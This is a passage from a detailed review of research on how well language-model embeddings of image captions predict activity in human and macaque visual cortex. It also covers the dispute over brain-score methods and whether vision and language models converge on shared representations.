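In *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025; preprint 2022), Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues gave each photograph's five captions to MPNet, a text embedder that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and averaged the five embeddings.

They used RSA to compare the embeddings with the responses in a small sphere of voxels. They did this for separate sets of 100 photographs, which together covered all those a person had seen three times, and averaged the results. They repeated the analysis for spheres all over the brain. The match was significant across high-level visual cortex, along the underside and outer side of the brain and up into the parietal lobe.

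An encoding model gave a similar map. Doerig and colleagues fitted it to each person's responses and tested it on the 515 shared photographs. Its accuracy came close to the level of agreement between people, which they measured by correlating one person's response in a voxel with the average response of the other seven. A model fitted to one person also predicted the responses of the others.

MPNet was trained only on text, but pictures influenced its training indirectly. Its developers fine-tuned this version to give similar embeddings to different sentences about the same scene. The training data included COCO captions, so the model learned to match sentences that different people had written about the same photograph. Some of those captions may have described the photographs used in the scanner. The main result doesn't depend on this fine-tuning, because later work found that language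 models without it also predict visual cortex, though less well.

Once fitted, the encoding model can predict a response to any sentence, even one that describes no photograph in the dataset. Doerig and colleagues wrote five sentences about people, such as "Some children playing", five about places and five about food, and compared the predicted activity. Sentences about people produced higher predictions in areas known to respond to faces and bodies, sentences about places in areas known to respond to scenes, and sentences about food in areas that earlier work had linked to food. This shows that the model had learned the right broad preferences, but it is an easy test. The researchers chose the sentences by hand, did not correct these maps for the number of voxels tested, and tested only distinctions that a list of category names could also make.

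Reading captions from brain activity is harder than predicting brain activity from captions. The researchers fitted a regression from activity in a person's visual cortex to the 768 numbers of the caption embedding. For each new photograph, they then searched 3.1 million captions from another collection for the one whose embedding was closest to the prediction. The captions they found were often good descriptions of what the person had seen, and the published examples range from the best predictions to the worst. The method can only return a sentence already in the collection, so it recovers the gist of a scene but not its details.

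### Which parts of a caption matter

A caption might predict brain activity simply because it names the objects in the picture. To test this, Doerig and colleagues replaced the full captions with reduced versions and repeated the RSA in early visual cortex and in three larger groups of higher visual areas. The table shows each version of an invented caption, "a boy slicing lemons at a kitchen table".

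| Version | What it keeps | Match with the brain, compared with the full caption |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of COCO's object categories | Person, knife and dining table present, all others absent | Worse |
| Average of word vectors for the categories | "person", "knife", "dining table" | Worse |
| MPNet embedding of the category names | "person knife dining table" | Worse |
| MPNet embedding of the nouns | "boy lemons kitchen table" | Worse, except in early visual cortex |
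| MPNet embedding of the verbs | "slicing" | Worse |
| Average of separate embeddings for each word | Every word, but none read together with the others | Worse |
| MPNet embedding of the scrambled caption | "lemons at a boy table slicing a kitchen" | About the same |

Adjectives, adverbs and prepositions alone gave very low scores. Doerig and colleagues suggest that these words carry less specific information in these captions than nouns and verbs do.

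The bottom two rows show that the caption's words have to be read together, but their order hardly matters. These results are compatible because a model can use the other words in a sentence without using their order. If a caption contains both "bat" and "pitcher", MPNet can use "pitcher" to distinguish the bat from the animal, wherever the two words appear. Embedding each word separately loses this information, while scrambling the sentence keeps it.

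Part of the full caption's advantage may arise simply because a model that reads the whole sentence can give small words less weight, whereas an average over separate words gives "a" and "at" as much weight as "lemons". The list of nouns avoids this problem and still did worse than the full caption, but it also lacks the verbs. A list of all the nouns, verbs and adjectives would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Doerig and colleagues tested these types of word one at a time.

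The scrambling test also doesn't show that visual cortex responds the same way regardless of who is doing what to whom. MPNet's embeddings of the scrambled captions had an average correlation of 0.91 with its embeddings of the originals, so scrambling didn't change the model's output much. COCO captions are simple, and usually only one arrangement of the words makes sense. Doerig and colleagues note that MPNet can recover the meaning of "road a dirt car driving is a on". The test therefore shows only that MPNet doesn't need grammatical captions to match brain activity on these photographs. A better test would use pairs of photographs whose captions contain the same words, such as a dog chasing a boy and a boy chasing a dog.

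A full caption can score reliably better than a list of nouns even if the nouns account for most of the score, so the controls also don't show that most of the match comes from combining words. In 2023, Colin Conwell and colleagues attributed much of the match to the objects and agents in the image.

### Vision networks that learn from captions

Doerig and colleagues also trained networks to take a photograph and produce the embedding of its caption, by reducing the cosine distance between each network's output and MPNet's. They used about 48,000 COCO photographs and left out every photograph in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For comparison, they trained networks with the same design, photographs and random starting values to produce the list of object categories instead.

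The networks trained on caption embeddings matched high-level visual cortex better than those trained on categories. The researchers could decode categories about equally well from both kinds of network, but they could decode caption embeddings less well from the category-trained networks. So learning to predict caption embeddings taught a network the categories, along with information that category training did not fully capture.

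They then compared the caption-trained networks with 13 vision models that earlier studies had found to predict visual cortex well. In the higher visual areas, the caption-trained networks did significantly better than all of them, except for one model in one group of areas. Some of the 13 had trained on hundreds of millions of images, but comparing the amounts of training data is a little unfair, because MPNet was itself trained on a great deal of text and the small caption-trained networks benefited from it. The ranking comes from RSA, and encoding models might rank the networks differently.

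These networks take images as input, so their success isn't evidence that a text-only model knows what things look like. They also matched brain activity better than the caption embeddings they had learned to produce. Doerig and colleagues had expected this, because the later layers of such a network can keep visual information that the caption leaves out, such as where an object is in the picture.

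### Better captions and better embeddings

A COCO caption is one sentence written by an online worker, and it summarizes a photograph poorly. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prediction of activity in visual cortex depends on the caption and how much on the language model that turns it into a vector. They used the 906 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset that all eight participants had seen. For each photograph, they took one COCO caption at random and had five vision-language models write short factual descriptions.

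Three of these models wrote captions averaging 28 to 37 words, and the others averaged 11 to 13. Adjectives made up 12–16% of the words in the longer captions and 6–8% in the shorter ones. For one photograph, the COCO caption mentions a train on tracks in the country, while the longest description includes the colours of the locomotive and tanker cars, the rust on the tracks and the green hills.

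Bavaresco and colleagues used five language models to turn all six types of caption into embeddings, then measured how well the embeddings predicted activity in areas that respond most to bodies, faces or places. Three of the models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, learned mainly by predicting words, while Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding are recent text embedders. The table gives estimated correlations for Qwen3 Embedding.

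| Areas | Encoding, COCO caption | Encoding, best machine-written type | RSA, COCO caption | RSA, best machine-written type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Faces | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Places | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 | four of the five types scored lower than COCO |

Richer captions therefore improved the encoding models only slightly, and even this gain comes from comparing a machine-written caption with a single human one. When Bavaresco and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all five COCO captions, as Doerig and colleagues had done, the human captions did about as well as the machine-written ones, so one good description seems to predict brain activity about as well as five hurried ones combined.

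Length may not be the only reason. Captions by the model Phi-4 were as short as COCO's and mentioned about as much visual detail, yet they predicted brain activity slightly better. Bavaresco and colleagues found them more fluent, meaning that another language model could predict each word more easily. They acknowledge that this measure favours machine-written text, but also point out that online workers, who wrote COCO's captions, get tired and bored.

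The choice of language model had a more consistent effect. The two text embedders did better than the three other models, and their embeddings also matched people's judgements better. Doerig and colleagues had found no significant differences between language models, probably because they tested only models built to embed sentences. A model trained to predict the next word may contain the same information about a scene, but its last-token embedding is not designed to summarise the sentence.

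Bavaresco and colleagues describe all five models as trained only on text. KaLM Embedding may not fit that description, because it started from the parameters of Gemma 3, a Google model whose larger versions also take images. Its lead over Qwen3 Embedding, which started from a text-only model, was very small, so the conclusion holds without KaLM Embedding.

They also gave the photographs themselves to vision models of two widely used designs, each trained in three ways. The best caption embeddings did only slightly worse than the image features in the encoding models, and about as well in RSA. In RSA, though, both accounted for less than half of the variance that a perfect model could explain, and both did worst in the areas that respond to places. Stronger vision models might outperform the caption embeddings by more.

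The near-tie applies only to high-level visual cortex. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), which also covers recordings from monkeys, reports that the average correlation in people's high-level areas was 0.332 for language models and 0.365 for vision models. In early visual cortex, the figures were 0.178 and 0.335. Captions rarely mention where the edges in a photograph are, so a language model has little information for predicting activity in early visual cortex.

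No single layer of a language model best matched every brain area. In Qwen3 Embedding, layer 24 best fitted the similarity patterns in face and body areas, while layer 31 best fitted those in place areas. Bavaresco and colleagues reported results for each model's best layer, which tends to favour models with many layers because they have more chances of a high score.

### People who read the captions

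The eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset also arranged 100 of the photographs on a screen, placing similar ones close together. Bavaresco and colleagues found that some caption embeddings matched these arrangements better than any of the image features. The best combination came close to the lower bound of the noise ceiling, so it agreed with a participant's arrangement almost as well as the average of the other participants' arrangements did. When people sort photographs of everyday scenes, they seem to rely largely on what is happening in them, which a good caption describes.

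In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) gave captions to people rather than models. In separate sessions at least a week apart, 63 people arranged 100 photographs from the same dataset and 100 sentences describing them. Each sentence appeared as an asterisk until the participant moved the cursor over it, which kept the screen uncluttered.

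The average arrangement of the sentences had a correlation of 0.781 with the average arrangement of the photographs. Pairs of single arrangements, one of sentences and one of photographs, had an average correlation of only 0.161. Averaging removes the quirks of individual participants, so the higher correlation reflects what people have in common, not how any one person sorts.

Simkova and colleagues then used the arrangements to predict similarity patterns in the brains of the eight people who had been in the scanner. They weighted each participant's arrangement to best fit part of the data, then tested the weights on the rest. The highest correlation was 0.363 for judgements of photographs and 0.353 for judgements of sentences, in much the same visual areas. Judgements of sentences still predicted similarity patterns in these areas when the researchers used only the first session, before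 those participants had seen any of the photographs. Adding either kind of judgement to the other improved the predictions very little, and the improvements were not statistically significant after correction for the number of places tested.

How people sort the captions therefore predicts activity in high-level visual cortex about as well as how they sort the photographs. This makes the success of text-only models less surprising, because the caption already contains most of what matters for this test. The readers were sighted, however, and may have pictured the scenes as they read. Simkova and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that MPNet, which has no visual experience, also matched the judgements.

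The choice of photographs probably made agreement easier. An algorithm had picked the 100 photographs to differ as much as possible in the embeddings of their captions. Such a set has many scenes that are easy to tell apart in words and few that differ only in colour, lighting or layout. An encoding model or an arrangement could do well on these photographs and still miss much of the difference between two pictures of lemons.

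### Areas that respond to a concept in any format

If captions and photographs produce similar arrangements, some parts of the brain may respond to a concept whether it is presented in words or as a picture. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for such regions in existing brain scans of 17 people. The participants saw each of 180 concepts, such as "bird" and "emotion", in three formats: in a sentence, surrounded by related words in a word cloud, and next to a picture.

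For each voxel, Ryskina and colleagues listed its average response to every concept in each format and correlated the lists:

C = ⅓ [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, word clouds) + r(word clouds, pictures)]

A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats gets a high C. Voxels with a reliably high C clustered in three parts of the left hemisphere: the temporal lobe, the lower frontal lobe, and an area on the underside of the brain involved in vision.

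They then fitted encoding models with embeddings from 15 models, 11 trained only on text and four trained on images as well. The more consistent a voxel was across formats, the better the embeddings predicted it, with a correlation of 0.33 in the area on the underside of the brain. Prediction there was almost uncorrelated with how strongly a voxel responded to language (0.01), so the models weren't predicting this area simply because it processes sentences. On the sentences and word clouds alone, the text-only models matched the three areas about as well as related models trained on images.

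These responses may be less independent of format than they seem, because the concept's name appeared in all three formats, including next to the pictures. The researchers who collected the scans had also asked participants to think about the concept's meaning. A voxel could therefore respond consistently because people read the same word each time. The Natural Scenes Dataset avoids this problem because its participants saw photographs without any words.

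Prediction also works in the other direction, from images to activity in the brain's language areas. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) tested this with scans of people reading captions. Language models' embeddings of the captions predicted the activity best, but vision models' embeddings of the photographs that the captions described were only slightly worse. The researchers also had an image generator draw several pictures for each caption and averaged the pictures' embeddings. The predictions improved as they added pictures, and in some cases approached those of the language models. A single picture contains many details that the sentence doesn't mention, and averaging probably removes most of them and keeps what the sentence describes.

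## What the match with visual cortex does and does not show

When people look at photographs, embeddings of the captions predict activity in their high-level visual cortex almost as well as features computed from the photographs. This finding has four main explanations, and more than one may be right.

Language may have influenced which things the human visual cortex represents as similar. Children learn the names of things while they are still learning to recognise them, and the visual cortex is connected to language areas. If so, a language model would match the visual cortex because language shaped both.

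Text and vision may instead both reflect the structure of the visible world. Dogs are more like cats than buses, both in how they look and in how people write about them. A brain that learns from sight and a model that learns from text could then reach similar arrangements of objects without either influencing the other.

The match may also be due mostly to the captions. Whoever wrote "a train coming down the tracks in the country" had looked at the photograph, picked out the train and ignored the clouds. If the visual cortex makes a similar selection, the language model only has to give similar descriptions similar embeddings to produce the match.

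Finally, the scoring method may overstate the match. An encoding model can use any of an embedding's hundreds of numbers that help predict a voxel's response, so any rich description of a picture might score well, even if it has little in common with what the brain does.

| Explanation | Expected result in monkeys | Other expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Language reshaped human vision | A much weaker match than in people | Damage to the connections between language and visual areas weakens the match |
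| Text and vision reflect the same world | A similar match | Vision models also predict how the brain responds to sentences |
| The caption writer selected what matters | A similar match, if monkeys' brains respond to the same things | The match depends on what the caption mentions |
| The method is too generous | A similar match | Simple or untrained features score nearly as well, and early visual areas match too |

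### Monkeys looking at the same photographs

Macaque monkeys have a visual system much like ours but no language. Conwell and colleagues reasoned that if language models predict human visual cortex because language reshaped it, they should predict macaque visual cortex less well than human visual cortex.

The human data came from the four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset who had seen all 1,000 shared photographs three times. The researchers showed the same photographs to six macaques, five with electrodes in inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, and one with electrodes in V1, the first stage of visual cortex. The monkeys earned rewards for keeping their eyes on a central point while each photograph appeared for 150 milliseconds. Each animal saw a typical photograph between 19 and 40 times.

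The researchers gave sixteen language models the five COCO captions for each photograph and averaged the resulting embeddings. They gave only the photographs to thirteen vision models trained on images alone and ten models, such as CLIP, trained on images paired with text. They then fitted encoding models on 500 photographs and tested them on the other 500. The table gives the average correlation for each group of models.

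| Brain area | Vision models | Vision models trained with text | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque inferotemporal cortex | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Language models can predict activity in the high-level visual cortex of an animal that does not understand language. This is strong evidence that most of the match does not depend on language in the viewer's brain.

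Electrodes and fMRI measure different things with different amounts of noise, so it is fairer to compare language models with vision models within each species than to compare raw scores between species. Language models reached about 91% of the vision models' score in people and 77% in monkeys. The wider gap in monkeys is what we would expect if language had some influence on human vision. But it could also arise because the monkeys had seen few natural scenes in their lives and saw each photograph only briefly, while people saw each one for three seconds. Conwell and colleagues add that fMRI may pick up later activity, including signals that other areas send back to the visual cortex, which the electrode recordings may miss.

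Two further results suggest that the match has similar causes in both species. The language models that best predicted human cortex also tended to best predict monkey cortex, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (0.53 for the vision models). In the two monkeys whose responses the researchers tracked over time, the accuracy of language and vision models rose and fell together. If caption embeddings captured only a later, more conceptual stage of processing, their accuracy should have peaked later than that of the vision models.

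The language models' low scores in early visual areas count against the idea that the method gives high scores to any rich set of features. Before the regression, the researchers converted every model's features to 5,920 dimensions, so the predictions for V1 used as many features as those for inferotemporal cortex. It is still possible that any good description of a scene's contents would score well in areas that respond to those contents.

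### Dividing up the explained variance

Conwell and colleagues then looked at the part of the human response that monkeys do not share. They predicted activity in human high-level cortex from the monkeys' inferotemporal responses, the best vision model and the best language model. They fitted a regression for each source, each pair and all three together, then separated the contributions by subtraction, as Ningyu Xu's group did with Llama and the human dimensions. They also predicted the monkeys' responses from human activity and the two models.

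| Source of the explained variance | Predicting people | Predicting macaques |
|---|---|---|
| The other species only | about 0% | about 0% |
| Vision model only | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Language model only | 14.6% | about 0% |
| The other species and the vision model | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| The other species and the language model | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| Both models, but not the other species | about 0% | 13.1% |
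| All three | 46.6% | 38.2% |

The percentages in each column add up to 100, so they are shares of the variance that the three sources explained together, which is only part of the brain's response to a photograph. The monkeys' responses account for 67% of the explained human variance. If language had produced the remaining third, the language model should have explained more of it than the vision model did, but it explained slightly less (14.6% against 18.4%). Conwell and colleagues conclude that language models predict visual cortex because text reflects the statistical structure of the visible world.

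The 12.1% shared by the monkeys and the language model but not the vision model also supports them. Captions evidently contain something that matters to primates that lack language and that this vision model did not learn.

One asymmetry in the table could point the other way, since the language model on its own adds 14.6% for people and nothing for monkeys. But human scans, with nearly 30,000 voxels, are a much richer source than 394 recording sites in five monkeys, so they probably leave less for a language model to add. Some of the variance that looks uniquely human may also have been missed by the few hundred electrodes in the monkeys. The split depends on the choice of models too, since a stronger vision model might explain some of what is now credited to the language model.

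The language model's own contribution was largest towards the front and sides of the visual areas, particularly in an area that responds to bodies. Conwell and colleagues suggest that this area represents how bodies and objects are arranged in a scene, and that some of this may be unique to humans. They also cite work in which language models' match with visual cortex did not extend to descriptions of events that unfold over time.

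### Evidence that language does affect visual cortex

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language modulates vision*, compared three vision models with the same architecture. MoCo learned from images alone, ResNet-50 from images with category labels, and CLIP from images with descriptions. All three take pictures as input, so the study did not test a text-only model.

The researchers used RSA on scans from four groups. Twenty-six hearing people named pictures of 95 objects aloud, and 32 deaf people named them in sign language. Another 33 people saw grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each is normally red. The fourth group was the three people who had looked at the THINGS photographs. In all four groups, CLIP accounted for some of the brain's similarity patterns that the other two models did not. This extra contribution was larger in the left hemisphere, where most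 people's language areas are, and about the same in deaf signers as in hearing speakers.

CLIP's advantage might come from its huge training set rather than language. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which the advantage shrank when a CLIP-style model and an image-only model were trained on the same pictures. So they looked for a difference in the brain that could not come from the models' training.

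Thirty-three stroke patients did the fruit and vegetable task. Their visual cortex was intact, but their strokes had damaged its connections with language areas to varying degrees. A scan that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres showed how intact these connections were. The important one ran between the left visual cortex and the left angular gyrus, which combines information from language and the senses. The more intact this connection was, the better CLIP matched the patient's visual cortex (r = 0.41) and the worse MoCo matched it (r = −0.50). The corresponding connection on the right side showed no such relation.

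This is the best evidence that language areas influence visual cortex while people look at things, but it is a correlation among 33 patients. The researchers tested connections with six language regions and found the effect for only one. The task may also have prompted people to use language, because saying whether strawberries are red while looking at a grey one requires stored knowledge that may be partly verbal. Chen and colleagues describe language as neither necessary nor sufficient for activity in this part of the cortex.

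In *When Vision Learns to Speak*, a poster from October 2026, Wen, Wang and colleagues compared people's brain scans with macaques' electrode recordings for the same natural images. Models trained with language, such as CLIP, predicted the human responses better than image-only models such as MoCo, but the image-only models fitted the macaque responses better. The human responses also reflected how people can use objects as tools. The advantage of training with language was smaller for animate things and was absent in areas that respond to faces.

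The poster's abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to weigh against Conwell and colleagues' result that training with text made no difference to how well vision models predicted human cortex. The studies disagree about where language matters. The comparison that trained both kinds of model on the same pictures found the remaining advantage mainly in areas for bodies and faces, whereas Wen and colleagues found none in face areas. Language probably does have some effect on human visual cortex, but it can't be the main reason that caption embeddings predict activity there, because the embeddings also predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys.

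### What the caption and the encoder contribute

We cannot tell from the monkey experiment whether the match comes from the structure of the world or from what caption writers choose to mention. Caption writers mention people, animals and food, and a monkey's visual cortex may well respond to the same things.

The machine-written captions that Bavaresco and colleagues tested show how much a caption's visual detail depends on the writer's choices. They measured this detail by adding up people's ratings of how strongly each word involves sight. COCO captions averaged 28, and the longest machine-written ones averaged 93. Yet the extra detail only slightly improved predictions in areas that respond to places. The first short sentence evidently contains most of what the encoding model can use. This may be because people describing a picture start with what matters most, which is an assumption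 of the caption explanation. It may also be because these areas respond mainly to the general kind of scene, which even a short caption reveals.

Some of the match doesn't require a caption, since Llama's embeddings of definitions also predicted activity in visual cortex in the study by Ningyu Xu's group. The people who wrote those definitions weren't describing the photographs shown in the scanner, though they could presumably see. But that study predicted only average responses to many photographs of the same object. To predict the response to a particular photograph, a language model needs a description of what is in it. The caption provides that description, and the model has learned from its training how the things mentioned relate to one another.

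A text embedder can also gain visual information in training. Doerig and colleagues' MPNet did so by learning from pairs of captions for the same photograph. If one caption is "a yellow fruit on a wooden board" and the other is "a lemon ready to be sliced", the model learns, without receiving an image, that both can describe the same scene.

Conwell and colleagues divided up the variance in the monkey study using its best language model, which was also an MPNet sentence encoder. If its developers tuned it on caption pairs too, part of the 14.6% that it alone explained may come from visual information it gained through the pairing.

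Caption pairs cannot explain the whole match. Bavaresco and colleagues' encoding models made significant predictions for at least 90% of voxels with every combination of caption and language model, including those with BERT and GPT-2, which learned by predicting words. They say the two text embedders that did better were fine-tuned on tasks such as searching, classifying and judging the similarity of texts. These embedders may have done better because they summarise sentences well, because their training data included caption pairs, or both. Training the same encoder with and without caption pairs would separate these possibilities.

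### Vision models and the brain's response to sentences

If vision and language reflect the same world, vision models should also predict activity in the brain's language areas. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* includes a strict version of this test, using scans of people who read sentences and saw no pictures. The researchers reduced each sentence to its content words, so that "The boy is eating pancakes" became "boy" and "pancakes". They then averaged vision models' embeddings of generated pictures, as they did for whole sentences, but each picture depicted a single word and the vision models had trained without any text.

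Even with a few pictures per word, the vision models predicted the language areas about as well as BERT and MPNet did from the same words, and in most cases better. For both kinds of model, full sentences gave better predictions than content words alone, so grammar and the way words combine also matter. But much of the response to a sentence seems to depend on which things it mentions, and a model can learn from images alone how those things relate.

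In the caption studies, a sighted person turned a picture into words. This experiment has the same weakness in reverse, because an image generator trained on captioned pictures turned words into images. Its images of a boy therefore already reflect what people call a boy.

The same study also found that readers' brains respond to more than the words on the page. When the researchers added plausible details to the sentences, such as maple syrup to "I had a pancake", embeddings of the longer versions predicted the scans better than embeddings of the sentences people had read. This worked for concrete, detailed sentences but not for a set of short and sometimes abstract ones. If reading about a pancake brings maple syrup to mind, part of the agreement between language and vision could come from details that readers imagine.

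### The dispute over brain scores

The strongest doubts about the method come from experiments on language, in which people read or listened. In an influential 2021 study, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three such datasets. GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, predicted brain activity best and reached the noise ceiling on one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain understands language by prediction.

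Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found a flaw in the study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which assigned individual sentences to the test set at random. Brain signals change slowly, so a person's responses to neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences say. If sentence three of a passage is in the test set and sentences two and four are in the fitting set, a model can predict the response to sentence three just by giving it an embedding like its neighbours'.

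To show how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no information about language. It gave similar vectors to moments close together in time and unrelated vectors to different passages. With the original data split, it matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. When they held out whole passages instead, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

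Simple features also explained most of GPT-2 XL's remaining advantage. Hadidi and colleagues built a second baseline from the position of each sentence or word and the rate at which words appeared, and for one dataset they added simple word vectors. This baseline accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one dataset, over 80% in another and nearly all of it in the third. In the first dataset, where people read passages, adding GPT-2 XL to the baseline significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels. When GPT-2 XL had random parameters, position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the variance it explained. Schrimpf and colleagues had interpreted the surprisingly high scores of such untrained models as a sign that the models' design may resemble the brain's.

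Feghhi, Hadidi and Song had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in *What are large language models mapping to in the brain?* (2024). They found that sentence length, position and word vectors explained most of a language model's brain score, and that sentence structure added a little.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed Hadidi and colleagues' preprint in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that the error was real and undermined the results in question, but feared that readers would dismiss the whole research programme. Many other groups had held out continuous stretches of data or entire stories. The three datasets were also small, with ten, five and five participants, and mostly used artificial texts. Nastase also noted that Schrimpf and colleagues had used only parts of the brain that respond strongly to sentences in general. A voxel that responds strongly to every sentence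 varies little in activity between them, which leaves little for a language model to predict.

The published paper restricts its conclusions to the three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues found that only one of 28 studies that used other data had split it at random. Parra (2026) also reports in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* that correlations between language models and fMRI responses survive when researchers reduce the number of dimensions or use a different measure of similarity.

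The random-split error is a much smaller threat to the picture experiments. Neighbouring sentences in a passage share a topic, but consecutive photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset can be unrelated, such as a pizza and then a train, and a caption contains no information about when the person saw the picture. Simple baselines still matter, though. Fitting full captions and lists of objects together, as Hadidi and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL and their baseline, would show how much of the captions' score the lists can account for.

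### How little of the embedding is needed

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, asked how much of an embedding an encoding model uses. They analysed three datasets of brain activity, recorded with fMRI or electrodes inside the skull while people listened to a podcast, a film or stories. For each language model, they searched for the few directions in its embeddings that best predicted brain activity, then fitted a new encoding model using only those directions.

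The researchers needed only 1–3% of the embedding's dimensions to predict brain activity as well as with the full embedding. In the podcast data, about 20 directions were enough on average. An analysis based on the directions in which the embeddings vary most typically needed hundreds, so the 20 were not simply those directions. Directions found with one group of listeners also worked for a new listener, although the researchers still had to fit that person's weights. The directions transferred less well between datasets, partly because the speech differed.

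A few dozen well-chosen directions often did better than the full set, which counts against the idea that language models score well only because the regression has thousands of numbers to choose from. But a model could have the right 20 directions and still represent most things quite differently from a person, so a high score is little evidence about the rest of the embedding. Noise in brain recordings may also limit how many directions anyone could detect. The finding also held for a network with random parameters, so low dimensionality is not in itself a sign of learned knowledge.

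Participants in that study did not look at pictures. If its finding also holds for captions, a few broad distinctions, such as whether a photograph contains people, food or buildings, may produce most of the match with visual cortex. An embedding could capture these distinctions without containing anything about how a lemon differs from a lime.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) tests another possible reason for high scores, that a model's match with the brain depends on how rich its features are rather than how well it predicts the next word. The researchers measured richness by estimating each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its embeddings vary. If richness is the reason, a model could match the brain because its features are useful for many purposes, even if it doesn't process language as people do.

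### Models with and without training on images

If text alone leaves out something important about how people understand words, a language model's match with the brain should improve after training on images. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* tested this with three pairs of models, each made up of a language model and a vision-language model built from it or from the same family. All the models received only text during the test. The brain data came from 52 people who read 148 sentences from five science articles in a scanner while their eye movements were tracked.

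When people read, their eyes sometimes jump back to an earlier word. The researchers measured how strongly each model linked each word to earlier ones, and used these links to predict how often readers jumped between the same words and their brain activity at the time. They always tested on an article they had left out of the fitting, which avoids the problem with neighbouring sentences.

Training on images made no practical difference to how well the models predicted activity across the whole cortex. The differences were −0.0006, 0.0005 and 0.0014 on a scale close to a correlation's, well within the ±0.01 range that the researchers had chosen as negligible. The result was the same with the models' embeddings.

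Two of the three pairs did show smaller effects. For Qwen2 and DeepSeek, the image-trained version predicted readers' backward jumps better, and its brain predictions improved relative to the text-only version's as sentences became more visual. How visual a sentence was accounted for only 2.0% and 2.8% of the differences between sentences, beyond the effects of the article and sentence length. Neither effect appeared in the third pair, where developers had changed the original language model less to make the image-trained one. The image-trained versions may have received more text during their further training, but that alone wouldn't obviously help most with visual sentences. Science articles are a poor place to look for an effect of sight, and more vivid texts might show a larger one.

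The models in a pair can score equally and still represent sentences differently. The two DeepSeek models predicted the brain equally well, but when the researchers compared them directly, their arrangements of sentences correlated at 0.81. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) found something similar in visual cortex, where models with nearly the same score in one region can differ sharply in their patterns of alignment across regions. The paper argues that ordinary scores may be enough to show that a model is useful for predicting the brain, but that a claim that the model and the brain compute in similar ways needs stronger evidence.

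Language and vision models score almost equally well at predicting responses in human high-level cortex, but each might predict a different part of the response, so the scores don't show that the two kinds of model represent a photograph in the same way. In the monkey study's analysis of human data, about a third of the explained variance was explained by only one of the two models.

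## Whether language models and vision models converge on one representation

Researchers can also compare language and vision models without brain recordings. They give a language model words or captions, give a vision model the matching pictures, and compare the two sets of embeddings.

### From pictures to words with a simple map

The early experiments looked for a simple map from one model's embeddings to the other's. *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations* (2020) trained a small model to predict an object's visual features from a language model's embedding of the word for it, then searched a collection of image patches for the closest match. With the text-only BERT, the right patch was among the top five 36% of the time. GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, did far worse. BERT's advantage disappeared as more of the surrounding text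 was hidden, so the advantage came from what the context revealed about the object.

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, connected a vision model to GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters, without changing either model. They trained only a linear map, a single table of weights that turns an image's features into vectors GPT-J can take as input in place of words. GPT-J received the converted image followed by the words "A picture of" and continued with a description.

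"Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space" compared three vision models. CLIP had learned from images with descriptions, NFRN50 from images with category labels, and BEIT from images alone, by filling in hidden parts. All three passed on general properties to GPT-J equally well, such as whether an animal is large or small. BEIT was worse at passing on exactly what the animal was, so GPT-J was more likely to confuse a hippo with an elephant. With the other two, GPT-J described pictures about as well as systems whose developers had also adjusted the vision model, the language model or both.

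A linear map can't do much processing, so the result suggests that the two kinds of model store similar distinctions in compatible ways. But the map was trained on about 3 million captioned images, which helped a lot in connecting sights to words. GPT-J can also guess details. Merullo and colleagues point out that once it has recognised a beach, it may mention a sandcastle whether or not the image features encoded one.

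Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, allowed themselves an even simpler map. For each concept they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many photographs, and a language model's embeddings of the word in many Wikipedia sentences. If a_i is the picture vector for concept i and b_i is the word vector, they looked for the rotation R that minimises

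Σ |R a_i − b_i|²

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis fits a matrix, R, that rotates or reflects one model's arrangement of concepts to match the other's. R can't stretch or bend the arrangement, so the method works only if the two already have similar shapes. Li and colleagues fitted R on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest by searching for the right word among 79,059.

With the best pairs of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest for about 64% of concepts, compared with 0.15% for a random choice. Matching words by length and frequency succeeded at most 0.6% of the time. Larger language models did better than smaller ones in the same family.

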